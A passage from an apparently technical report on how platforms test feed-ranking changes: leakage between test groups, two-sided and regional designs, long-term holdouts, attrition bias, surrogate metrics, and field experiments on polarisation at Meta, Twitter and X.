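Suppose the old ranking tries out many new videos, and training the model on the resulting data adds 6 minutes to each user's daily viewing. Data from the new ranking would add only 2 minutes. After a full release, the poorer training data would therefore reduce daily viewing by 4 minutes per user. In a test with two equal groups and a shared model trained on data from both, each group would gain 4 minutes, so comparing the groups would show none of this loss.

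Brennan and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Cluster randomisation puts people with similar tastes in the same group, since the model learns most about a person from similar people. If 30% of this learning happens between clusters, the error in our example falls from 4 minutes to 1.2.
- A data-diverted test gives each group its own model, trained only on that group's data. With half the data each, the groups gain 3 minutes and 1 minute. The test then measures a loss of 2 minutes, so the error is also 2.
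- A user-corpus co-diverted test splits the items as well as the users, and people see only their own group's items. The error is again 2 minutes, plus a further error if one ranking suffers more than the other from having fewer items.

In this simple model, clusters work better than separate data if less than half of the learning happens between clusters.

Brennan and colleagues studied how these errors develop over time by simulating 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items over 100 rounds. They compared four recommendation algorithms in pairs. In their main comparison, all three remedies reduced the error of an ordinary test. Splitting users and items worked best, and using clusters worked worst. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated how often people chose items nearly tenfold.

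How the remedies ranked depended on the algorithms and on how distinct users' tastes were. For one pair of algorithms, splitting users and items produced the largest error when tastes were very distinct. Clusters gave less precise estimates but avoided the new errors that come from having less data or fewer items. A simulation with 100 users can show which errors are possible, but it is a poor guide to their size on a platform with millions of users.

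The field evidence comes from the test described earlier, in which more recent videos also reached control countries with viewing habits similar to those of treated countries. The leakage seems to have run mainly from treated to control countries, since viewing of recent videos in treated countries was almost unrelated to how much their viewing overlapped with that of other treated countries. Brennan and colleagues did not run an ordinary test for comparison, so the result does not show how much error clustering by country removed.

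Training each model only on its own group's data could let a retraining loop develop inside a test, because the new model would learn only from people whose feed rewards comments. But at a 1% stage, that model would have only 1% of the data and would probably make worse predictions. The platform could make the comparison fairer by giving an equally small control group its own model, but both models would then be worse than the one it would release. Li and colleagues add that training and storing separate neural networks is impractical for companies that run many tests in parallel.

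Some researchers accept the leakage instead. In the sleep campaign described earlier, Luo and colleagues treated only 10% of users and let the recommender learn from everybody. They expect that any leakage made their estimates too small.

### When an ordinary test still picks the better algorithm

A company that only wants to know which of two algorithms is better can tolerate some error in the estimated size of the difference. Li and colleagues therefore ask when shared data would make the worse algorithm look better. They study bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality and have to balance exploring, to learn which option is best, against exploiting what they already know.

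They find that the answer depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. If it explores too much, it keeps choosing poor options whether or not it shares data, so an ordinary test identifies the better algorithm. An algorithm that explores too little can learn from the data the other algorithm collects by exploring, so the test can favour the worse algorithm.

Li and colleagues' main example of too little exploration is a "greedy" algorithm, which always chooses the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck with a poor option, so its expected losses grow in proportion to time. They prove that when it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its expected losses stay below a fixed limit, however long the test runs. The other algorithm still incurs losses from exploring, so the greedy one looks better. They found the same reversal in simulations with two options,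 which succeeded 80% and 20% of the time.

If the average outcome over all users gets worse as a ramp gives the apparently better algorithm a larger share of them, that algorithm may have been relying on its rival's data. This check doesn't require separate models, but it compares different periods, so an outside event could cause a false alarm or hide a real problem. The decline may also appear only when very few users still have the algorithm that explores.

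These results are useful for choosing between learning algorithms but less useful for guardrail metrics. The options in the model have fixed quality, so creators never respond. A platform also needs to know how large a harm is, and at the 50% stage the estimate for our comment weight has the right sign but is still small enough to pass the guardrail.

### Producers, and producers with their viewers

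A platform can randomise creators instead of viewers, for example by boosting the posts of 1% of them. But creators compete for the same viewers, so the boosted creators might gain 20% more views by taking views from the others. They could not all gain this way if the platform boosted every creator equally. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) explains that ordinary tests are inadequate for measuring effects on creators when a change redistributes feedback like this.

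Li and colleagues describe a partial solution from earlier research. The platform calculates how it would rank posts if all had the boost, then gives the boosted 1% their positions from that ranking. This makes the positions more realistic, but it doesn't reproduce what creators would post after a full release.

Two-sided tests assign both creators and viewers to groups, and viewers see only creators from their own group. Chen and colleagues used this design on the short-video app Kwai to test a system that finds 200 suitable viewers for each new video. In a seven-day test, the first version of the system raised the number of new videos that reached 1,000 views by 11.7%. Creators took longer to respond. In a separate test of the final version, the number who posted each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher after 21 days.

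Producers changed their behaviour during this test. Our platform could use the same design to see whether creators post more provocative material when their whole audience has the new comment weight. But creators also watch and copy one another, so new styles could still spread between the groups.

Isolating the groups can itself reduce viewing, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found at Snap in *The Price of Isolation*. Every group in their test had the same ranking, so any difference had to come from the isolation. The main effect was on exploration content, which is new material from creators the viewer has no connection to. When they kept the share of viewers in a group at 10% and reduced the share of creators those viewers could see from 70% to 10%, time spent on exploration content fell by 12.3% and the number of stories that viewers completed fell by 19%. In a smaller group, with 2%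 of users, viewing time fell by 29.8%. Effects on the feed as a whole were about a tenth as large.

A larger platform might seem able to avoid this cost, since even 10% of a vast catalogue is vast. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how much better the very best matches are than the merely good ones. If exceptional matches provide much of the value, the loss is approximately

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

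where p is the share of creators that remains and α is smaller when exceptional matches matter more. If α is 10, keeping 10% of creators loses about 21% of the value of the best match, and adding more videos to the platform doesn't reduce this loss. If match quality instead follows an exponential distribution, where exceptional matches matter less, the loss is about 16% with a million candidate videos and 11% with a billion. The results from Snap are consistent with the first case.

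This loss affects both groups in a two-sided test, so the platform can still compare them, but the result describes a service with less good material. Creators also receive less engagement on average, which could change what they post. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating the loss before a test, then using larger groups or another design if it is too large. On a social network, the more basic problem is that people would notice if 90% of their friends disappeared, whereas a video app can hide 90% of creators without most viewers noticing.

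### Alternating over time

In a switchback test, the platform gives everyone the new ranking in some periods and the old ranking in others. Users on different rankings therefore can't affect each other within a period, but effects can carry over from one period to the next. In an example from Li and colleagues, a shopper sees a product under one algorithm and buys it under the next, so it is unclear which algorithm caused the sale. Demand also changes with the weather and the economy, so the platform needs many periods to separate these changes from the effect of the ranking.

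If our platform switched the comment weight on and off each day, creators would adapt to a mixture of the two rankings. Their more provocative posts would appear on both kinds of day, so the comparison would miss most of the harm. Longer periods would give creators time to adapt to each ranking. But if they needed three weeks after each switch, and the platform then measured the outcome for another three weeks, it could fit only eight periods into a year.

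A switchback would also expose all 500 million users the first time the platform turned on the new ranking, which a ramp is meant to prevent. Switchbacks suit effects that appear and disappear within hours, such as a quarrel that lasts one evening. Even then, alternating within a few regions is safer than alternating across the whole platform.

### Regions and countries

A regional test gives everyone in a place the same ranking. It works best when producers and their audiences live in the same place, as employers and job seekers usually do. Facebook used one to test a ranking change that promoted job adverts with few applications. Karrer and colleagues report that an ordinary test found a 71.8% rise in applications to jobs that had none. When Facebook instead randomised commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, the rise was 49.7%. The ordinary test overstated the rise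 because people in the treatment group applied to these jobs first, so later applications from the control group no longer counted as going to a job with none.

The regional test also detected a response from producers. In two and a half weeks, the probability that an employer posted another job rose by 17%, but the margin of error was 15.7 percentage points, so the true effect could have been from about 1% to 33%. The world has fewer than 20,000 commuting zones, which limits the precision of such tests.

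Platforms have considered similar designs for social feeds. @Scale's *Measurement and analysis of predictive feed ranking models on Instagram*, a conference talk about the launch of Instagram's ranked feed, covers tests by country, tests on separate parts of the social network, and experiments on the people who post.

Regions can also have different treatment shares at the same time, which solves the problem of outside events between the stages of a ramp. Suppose our platform randomly assigns some countries to 0%, some to 50% and some to 100%, and creators mostly serve their own country. After everyone has adapted, the averages are 10, 15 and 22 hostile posts per 100 views. If a worldwide event then adds 2 to each average, the difference between full release and no release is still 12. Because some countries have a full release, the test can also reveal the kind of threshold discussed earlier.

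The number of countries limits what such a test can show. With six countries, the platform can choose three for the new ranking in 20 ways. Even if the three treated countries had the three largest increases in hostility, chance alone would produce a split that clear, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. With eight countries, four on each ranking, the probability falls to 3%, so eight is about the minimum for a convincing result from a simple random draw. Pairing similar countries and treating one of each pair makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer possible assignments, so the platform needs at least six pairs.

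Detecting smaller harms requires more countries. Suppose that, without any ranking change, the change in hostile posts per 100 views varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.5. A test with eight countries would then have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 1.2 posts, and a test with 40 countries would have the same chance of detecting an increase of about 0.45. Eight countries would be enough to detect the increase of 12 in our example. But a bitter election in one of so few countries could noticeably distort the result, even with millions of users in each country.

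### Producers with a worldwide audience

Regional tests can miss how creators with worldwide audiences would respond to a new ranking. Suppose one creator gets 95% of their views in countries with the new ranking, and another gets only 5% there. If the new comment weight doubles the views of provocative posts there, the first creator's total views of such posts rise by 95% and the second's by 5%. The second creator has little reason to change what they post, even though people in the treated countries may watch them more than any local creator.

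Ego-clusters do not solve this, because LinkedIn removes the creators with the largest audiences before it forms the clusters. A switchback would reach a creator's whole audience, but it would have to change every user's feed for weeks at a time.

A two-sided test can give a worldwide creator an audience that is entirely on the new ranking, because it assigns users regardless of where they live. An ordinary creator in such a test loses viewers but also loses rivals, so their total views may hardly change. A very popular creator can't make up the loss this way. If half of all users watch a creator, a test group with 10% of users can provide at most a fifth of that creator's usual audience. The creator would notice and might respond to the lost views instead of the new ranking. There are also few such creators to compare. Splitting the 200 largest into two groups would leave only 100 in each,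 and creators in one group would still watch and copy those in the other.

None of these designs is therefore good at measuring how a new ranking affects producers with worldwide audiences. A platform can record what its largest creators post before the ramp begins and look for changes as most of their audience moves to the new ranking. Without a control group for these creators, it would have to judge whether the ranking or something else caused any change.

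## Long-term holdouts and changing populations

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old ranking for months or years after other users receive a change. It is the optional last phase of LinkedIn's ramp. If our platform gives the new comment weight to 99% of its users and leaves the other 5 million on the old ranking, it can keep comparing the two groups and catch effects that take a year to appear.

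A holdout can also reveal rare harm. A test with 5 million people in each group would probably miss the earlier example's rise from 1.0 to 1.2 severe cases per 100,000. A holdout that lasts ten times as long would record about 500 cases among its 5 million members, compared with about 600 expected at the new ranking's rate. Chance would hardly ever cause a gap that large if the cases are mostly independent.

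### Google's study of user learning

If a search engine shows many poor adverts, people gradually stop looking at them. Google researchers call this ads blindness. It is an example of user learning, where people change their behaviour in response to experience. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that running an A/B test for longer doesn't measure user learning well, because the direct effect of the adverts also varies with the season and with other updates, and even small variations can hide the slow change in users.

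Google used two designs to separate the effects. In the first, it showed two fixed groups different adverts for months and then showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had experienced before.

The second design tracks learning while it happens. One group gets the new adverts every day. Google draws another group afresh each day from people who normally see the old adverts, and shows them the new ones that day. On any given day, both groups see the same adverts and differ only in past exposure.

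Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Google later cut the number of adverts on smartphones by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this benefited both users and the business. According to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), the industry's usual way of measuring user learning is based on this work. Microsoft's own method tracks how the effect changes during an ordinary test, so it needs no second group, but it makes a seasonal change easier to mistake for learning.

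These designs require people to stay in the same group. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) points out that a system that chooses the number of adverts separately for each search cannot show what happens to someone who always sees three. On the Asian app store it describes, showing six adverts per search instead of one raised revenue per user by 43% but lowered daily engagement by up to 2.2%. Among people who saw at least four per search, engagement kept falling over time.

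On a personalised feed, as with a rollback, any remaining difference between the groups could come from the users or from what the recommender has learned about them. The platform could separate these two causes by resetting the stored profiles of a random half of each group.

### Effects that grow, fade or reverse

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants noted that on social media, a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test shows only about 28% of the long-run effect.

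Sigerson and colleagues also collect published cases in which effects changed over time:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora varied its number of audio adverts | Measured at two months | Up to more than twice as large after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
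| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

The last case is the most relevant to our comment weight. Facebook assigned a random group to a feed with fewer safeguards against low-quality content. Removing the safeguards against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. The group became more active at first but less active later, so a one-month test would have favoured removing the safeguards.

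Most participants thought such reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. But participants named changes to content-quality signals as one of the exceptions, and a weight that promotes provocative posts could well behave like such a change. The evidence also mostly concerns engagement and revenue, and harm to users could grow for years without affecting either.

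### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. Another random 4% got the ranked feed and served as the comparison group. Twitter assigned new accounts at creation, and all assignments were permanent.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this experiment to study posts by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. It measured amplification, which is how much more likely people with the ranked feed were than people without it to encounter a group's posts. An amplification of 100% means they were twice as likely.

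In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it amplified the right-wing party by 167% and the left-wing party by 43%. In the United Kingdom, the figures were 176% and 112%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. The researchers found no link between party and amplification for individual politicians. The party and individual results can both hold because a party's total audience also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap.

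The holdout shows how two feeds distributed the same posts, but not what politicians would have written if Twitter had never introduced ranking. People with the chronological feed also saw posts that others had found in the ranked feed and shared, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the true effects. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

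*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites two further results from the same holdout. People with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. This doesn't show that ranking by engagement reduces abuse, because Twitter's ranked feed also took account of quality.

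### A recent holdout at Netflix

From February to April 2025, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on its existing recommender while another received every improvement released during those 60 days. Aridor, Chou and colleagues analysed the experiment, which included 8.6 million subscribers, in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%. They also shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. The effects on engagement were stable or growing throughout.

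This is a cumulative holdout, which measures the combined effect of many changes. It can show whether a year's launches had the total effect expected from their separate tests, but it can't identify which change caused a problem, and the benefits of several good changes could mask the harm from a bad one. Our platform would therefore need a separate holdout for the comment weight. Sixty days is also too short to show whether a recommender changes which films and series studios make.

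### Harm that reaches the holdout

People in a holdout keep the old ranking, but they use a platform that the new ranking has shaped. Suppose the comment weight has reached 99% of users and creators have adapted. Those users now see 22 hostile posts per 100 views, and people in the holdout see 19. Comparing the two groups shows an increase of 3, which is within the guardrail's limit, although the full-release effect is 12. Running the holdout longer would not correct this. Cunningham and colleagues note the same limitation in several platforms' chronological holdouts, which measured effects on viewers but not on producers or other users.

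The old ranking is also hard to preserve. If the platform keeps retraining the old model on everyone's data, the model learns mostly from people who see the new ranking. If the platform freezes it, the model becomes outdated as new topics and creators appear, which makes the new ranking look better than it is. Twitter's control feed largely avoided this problem because sorting posts by time requires no trained model. Temporary ranking changes can also alter a comparison midway, as emergency measures did during the 2020 election study covered in the next section.

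To detect harm that reaches everyone, a platform would have to hold out whole communities or countries, which raises the difficulties described in the previous section.

### Fixed cohorts and open populations

A platform has an open population, meaning that people join and leave while a test runs. If 2% of users leave each month and newcomers replace them, about 22% of users after a year will have joined since the start.

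Analysts can follow a fixed cohort of everyone assigned at the start, including those who later leave. This shows how the ranking change affected those people, but it misses newcomers. Analysts can instead measure whoever is using the platform on a given day. This describes current users, but the holdout and treatment groups may no longer be comparable, because the ranking may have influenced who stayed.

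Even the starting cohort may not represent all users. In a one-week test, someone who visits every day is certain to appear, while someone who visits on one random day a month has about a 23% chance. Frequent users are therefore overrepresented, and they may react differently from occasional users.

A platform can include newcomers by randomly assigning them to a group when they join, as Twitter did, and can then analyse people by joining date. People who joined before the change may react to the switch itself because they remember the old ranking. Those who joined later have known only one ranking, so a harm that mainly affects newcomers would show up among them first. This method still leaves out people who never joined because the platform had become unpleasant. Someone who quits and later opens a new account may also end up in the other group.

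### When the most vulnerable leave

Measuring only the people who remain on a platform can make a harmful change look beneficial. Suppose the control group has 1,000 people who rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10. Of these, 200 are vulnerable and score 3, and the other 800 score 7. The treatment group started out the same, but the new ranking lowers the vulnerable people's scores to 2.8 and the others' to 6.9, and drives out half of the vulnerable people. The 900 who remain average about 6.4, compared with 6.2 in the control group.

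| | Old ranking | New ranking, including those who left | New ranking, only those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 200 scoring 3 | 200 scoring 2.8 | 100 scoring 2.8 |
| Other people | 800 scoring 7 | 800 scoring 6.9 | 800 scoring 6.9 |
| Average score | 6.2 | 6.08 | 6.44 |

Everyone is worse off, yet the average among those who remain is 0.24 higher than in the control group. Randomisation doesn't prevent this because people leave after the platform has assigned them to groups. The platform could notice the problem by counting how many people remain in each group, here 900 and 1,000.

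In another long-running holdout, Facebook has shown almost no adverts since 2013 to a random group of users, whom it assigns when they sign up. The group made up 0.5% of users in 2022. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) offered various sums to 53,166 users, some with adverts and some without, to give up Facebook for a month, and honoured a random 2% of their choices. The median value people put on a month of Facebook was $31.04 with adverts and $31.95 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the researchers surveyed only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days, so the result leaves out anyone whom adverts had already driven away.

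### Why early results can mislead

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, presents a simple model of how joining and leaving affect tests. The same number of people join in each period. At the end of the period, each user leaves for good with probability

chance of leaving = (1 − q) × (1 − e)

Here q is the quality of the person's recommendations, and e is how inclined the person is to stay for reasons the recommender cannot observe. Both lie between 0 and 1. The population settles when as many people leave as join.

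In one simulation, a new algorithm raises recommendation quality (q) from 0.25 to 0.44 for people who had poor recommendations and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for people who had good ones. Average quality rises at first, from 0.625 to 0.637, and fewer people leave, so the algorithm would look successful on both measures in an A/B test run in the first period. The number of users grows for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh. It eventually settles about 3.5% below that level, with average quality down to 0.611.

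The early result is misleading because the two groups respond at different speeds. People with poor recommendations tend to leave soon, so the effect of keeping more of them appears quickly. The most loyal users' chance of leaving rises only from 6.3% to 7.4% per period, which is hardly noticeable at first. But this shortens their average stay from 16 periods to about 13.5, and over time the platform loses more of them than it gains from the other group.

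Ma suggests that a period might be a month for a service with monthly billing, so even a six-month test could show growth when the long-run effect is a decline. With other values in the model, the decline takes up to 69 periods to appear. The model is deliberately simple. For example, it assumes that people who leave never return and that the number who join doesn't depend on quality. It shows that such a reversal is possible but doesn't estimate how often one occurs. A platform can check for the pattern by measuring departures separately for loyal and occasional users, since a small rise in departures among loyal users may matter more than a large fall among occasional ones.

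### Accounting for people who left

The basic remedy is to analyse everyone by original assignment, whether or not they stayed. This is easy for outcomes the platform can observe for everybody. For example, someone who has left spends zero minutes in the app, and analysts should include that zero. Wellbeing is harder because the platform can no longer measure it after a person leaves.

The platform can survey people who left. In the example, the treatment group's average is 5.8 plus a tenth of the average score among the 100 leavers. This is below the control group's 6.2 if the leavers average less than 4, so even a rough survey could show whether the change did harm. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and some leavers may have recovered since they left. That recovery is part of the change's effect on them, but it makes their answers a poor guide to how they felt while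 they were still on the platform.

Without a survey, analysts can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data. If all 100 leavers score 0, the treatment group averages 5.8, and if all score 10, it averages 6.8. The effect therefore lies between −0.4 and +0.6.

Lee bounds give a narrower range by considering only people who would stay under either ranking. They require an assumption, such as that the new ranking drives some people out but never keeps anyone who would otherwise have left. Since 10% of the treatment group left, analysts calculate the control group's average twice, once without the lowest 10% of scores and once without the highest 10%. These averages are 6.56 and 6.11, compared with 6.44 in the treatment group, so the effect on people who would stay is between −0.11 and +0.33. The true effect is −0.11, but the range does not rule out an improvement.

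Information from before the test can narrow the range further. If the platform had already recorded who was vulnerable, it could do the calculation separately for each group and would find effects of −0.2 and −0.1. Real scores would vary more within each group, so some uncertainty would remain.

Aridor and colleagues used Lee bounds for a related problem. Better recommendations led people to play extra titles, which they often liked less than their first choices. This could lower the average match between viewers and titles even if no existing choice got worse. The researchers could not consistently tell from the bounds whether the match had improved or worsened.

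### Assignment and exposure

People assigned to a new ranking may rarely see what it changes. In the sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, 18.48% of the treatment group received a reminder video, compared with 2.26% of the control group, for which the platform did not boost these videos. The log of who received a video was also a check on the experiment. Among people who never opened the app at night, the two groups received reminder videos at almost identical rates, as they should have.

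The people who received a video include more night-time users than those who did not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Luo and colleagues instead divided the effect of assignment by the difference in exposure, 16.22 percentage points. This gives a rise in night-time use of about 93% among people who received a video because of their assignment, compared with 14.75% across the whole treatment group. The calculation assumes that assignment affected people only by showing them a video.

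A release decision depends mainly on the first figure, because many users would also be unexposed to the change after a release. The second figure shows how strongly a change can affect the people it reaches, even when the average moves much less.

Exposure logs can also show when the groups have mixed. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week experiment on a job-matching platform that randomised recruiters. Many job seekers dealt with recruiters from both groups, so the researchers repeated their analysis using only those exposed to a single group. This removed about 70% of the observations. The remaining job seekers may also have been unrepresentative, since active job seekers are more likely to encounter both groups. Such analyses are a useful check on the main result but should not replace it.

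Harm can also change exposure. If hostile posts lead someone to visit half as often, that person sees fewer of them, and the harm may appear to fade. The platform should therefore record hostile posts both per person and per view, and keep comparing people by the groups they were originally assigned to.

### Short-term surrogates for long-term outcomes

Most platforms can't wait a year before every launch, so they estimate long-term effects from early measurements called surrogates. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the same metric. If effects on daily users have typically doubled between the second week and the sixth month, a 0.1% fall in the second week predicts a 0.2% fall in the sixth month. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop found that more elaborate methods often do no better.

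A surrogate can also help when the outcome takes a long time to observe. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender that used early signs of whether listeners would keep returning to a show, instead of waiting 60 days to find out. In an A/B test, it recommended new shows as often as before but seems to have chosen more shows that listeners kept returning to.

A surrogate index combines several early measures into one prediction, usually from records of past users. It is reliable only under strong assumptions:

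- No hidden factor, such as free time, influences both the early measures and the long-term outcome.
- The change affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures.
- The relationship in past data also holds for the new change.

Our comment weight could violate all three. People with more free time comment more and stay longer, even if commenting does nothing to keep them. Hostile threads could wear people down without reducing comments in the first week. Suppose every 1% rise in comments in past tests came with a 0.2% rise in users six months later, because those changes helped friends find each other's posts. If the new weight raises comments by 10% by provoking quarrels, the index predicts 2% more users, even though the number of users could fall.

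*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives an example from search engines, where worse results make people search more at first but eventually drive them away. The app-store study similarly found up to 3% more searches per user at higher advert loads. A platform that treated more searches as a sign of satisfaction would be wrong in both cases.

More data about past users does not solve the problem. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, even observational methods with many control variables often gave biased estimates of long-term effects and sometimes got the direction wrong. A surrogate index can also give a misleadingly narrow margin of error, because the margin accounts for chance but not for mistaken assumptions.

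Learning the relationship between early and late effects from past experiments is usually better, but chance can still exaggerate it. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will score higher both in the first week and after six months, even if the change being tested did nothing. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in two, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

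A platform also needs some long experiments to check whether its surrogate works, but it has the fewest of these for harmful changes. Teams usually stop a test that is clearly going badly, so they rarely learn what would have happened a year after the early warning signs.

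## Field experiments on attitudes and wellbeing

Activity records cannot show whether a ranking change makes people more hostile to their political opponents or less happy. To find out, researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks or months and surveyed them.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about its rival. Participants rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 30 has a gap of 50.

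### The 2020 election studies

Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several experiments. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how they recruited participants through survey invitations at the top of users' feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million people saw an invitation and 1.3% agreed to take part. Those who agreed were unusually heavy users. One control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, so the researchers weighted the results to better represent ordinary users.

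In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some participants to a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual algorithm. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

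A second experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, while the share from politically moderate sources rose from 22.6% to 26.2%. Polarisation again didn't change measurably. Nyhan and colleagues report a third experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

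The researchers suggested several reasons for these results. Three months may be too short, and people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm. Posts linking to political news also made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the election period, so even a large change in political news alters little of the feed.

### A control feed that changed during the experiment

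During the experiment, Meta also changed the algorithm that served as the control. It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some of which reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). Guess and colleagues did not report these measures in their paper.

Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams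 defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that the measures' true effect could have been larger than 24% if a surge in election misinformation offset part of it.

Guess and colleagues had already cautioned that a different ranking algorithm might have given different results. Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that they stood by their process and findings after the criticism. Meta had said that neither it nor its researchers could restrict or tamper with the findings, but this assurance doesn't address a change to the feed under study. The editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, thought the criticism important enough to add their own editorial, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

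The dispute is mainly about what people saw. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had partly toned down, so its finding of no effect on attitudes is weaker evidence about the algorithm that Facebook users have at other times. The dispute doesn't show that the chronological feed had an effect on attitudes that the experiment missed.

A detailed log would have helped settle the question. Jackson helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the likelihood, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. Meta withdrew this measure in early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Another measure stopped Facebook from recommending groups less than 21 days old, and Meta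 never reversed it. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once.

For each such change, a platform needs to record the rule and its thresholds, when it started and stopped, and which test groups received it. It should also store the ranking version with every feed it serves. Suppose our platform is testing the comment weight for four weeks, and users see 11 hostile posts per 100 views with the new ranking and 10 with the old. After two weeks, engineers add an emergency filter that works only on the old ranking, and the old ranking's figure falls to 6. The average difference over the four weeks is 3, although the comment weight's usual effect at this stage is 1. With a log of when the filter started, analysts can measure the two periods separately.

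An emergency filter begins at about the same time as the events that prompted it, so even a complete log isn't enough to distinguish their effects. Measuring the filter's effect requires a randomly chosen group of users who don't receive it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments mostly tested the effects of taking something away from people who had used Facebook's algorithm for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

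Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Across all questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

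Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on these views. That comparison included 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 for switching it on, and was precise enough to rule out a shift back of the same size. Neither change significantly affected affective polarisation, party loyalty or wellbeing.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. After seven weeks, the researchers checked what the chronological feed would show each person. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, which preserved much of its influence.

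This could also explain why removing Facebook's algorithm changed so little. But people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, though unrecorded traits such as a wish for control could still contribute to it. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, so a different algorithm or audience might produce a different result.

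When a platform removes a ranking change from people who already have it, some of the effects remain, as they do after a rollback, so the platform can't learn what the change has done by removing it. A holdout group that never had the new ranking, like Twitter's, avoids this problem.

### Reranking without the platform's help

Experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Some researchers work without it by using a browser extension that rearranges the feed on the participant's own computer.

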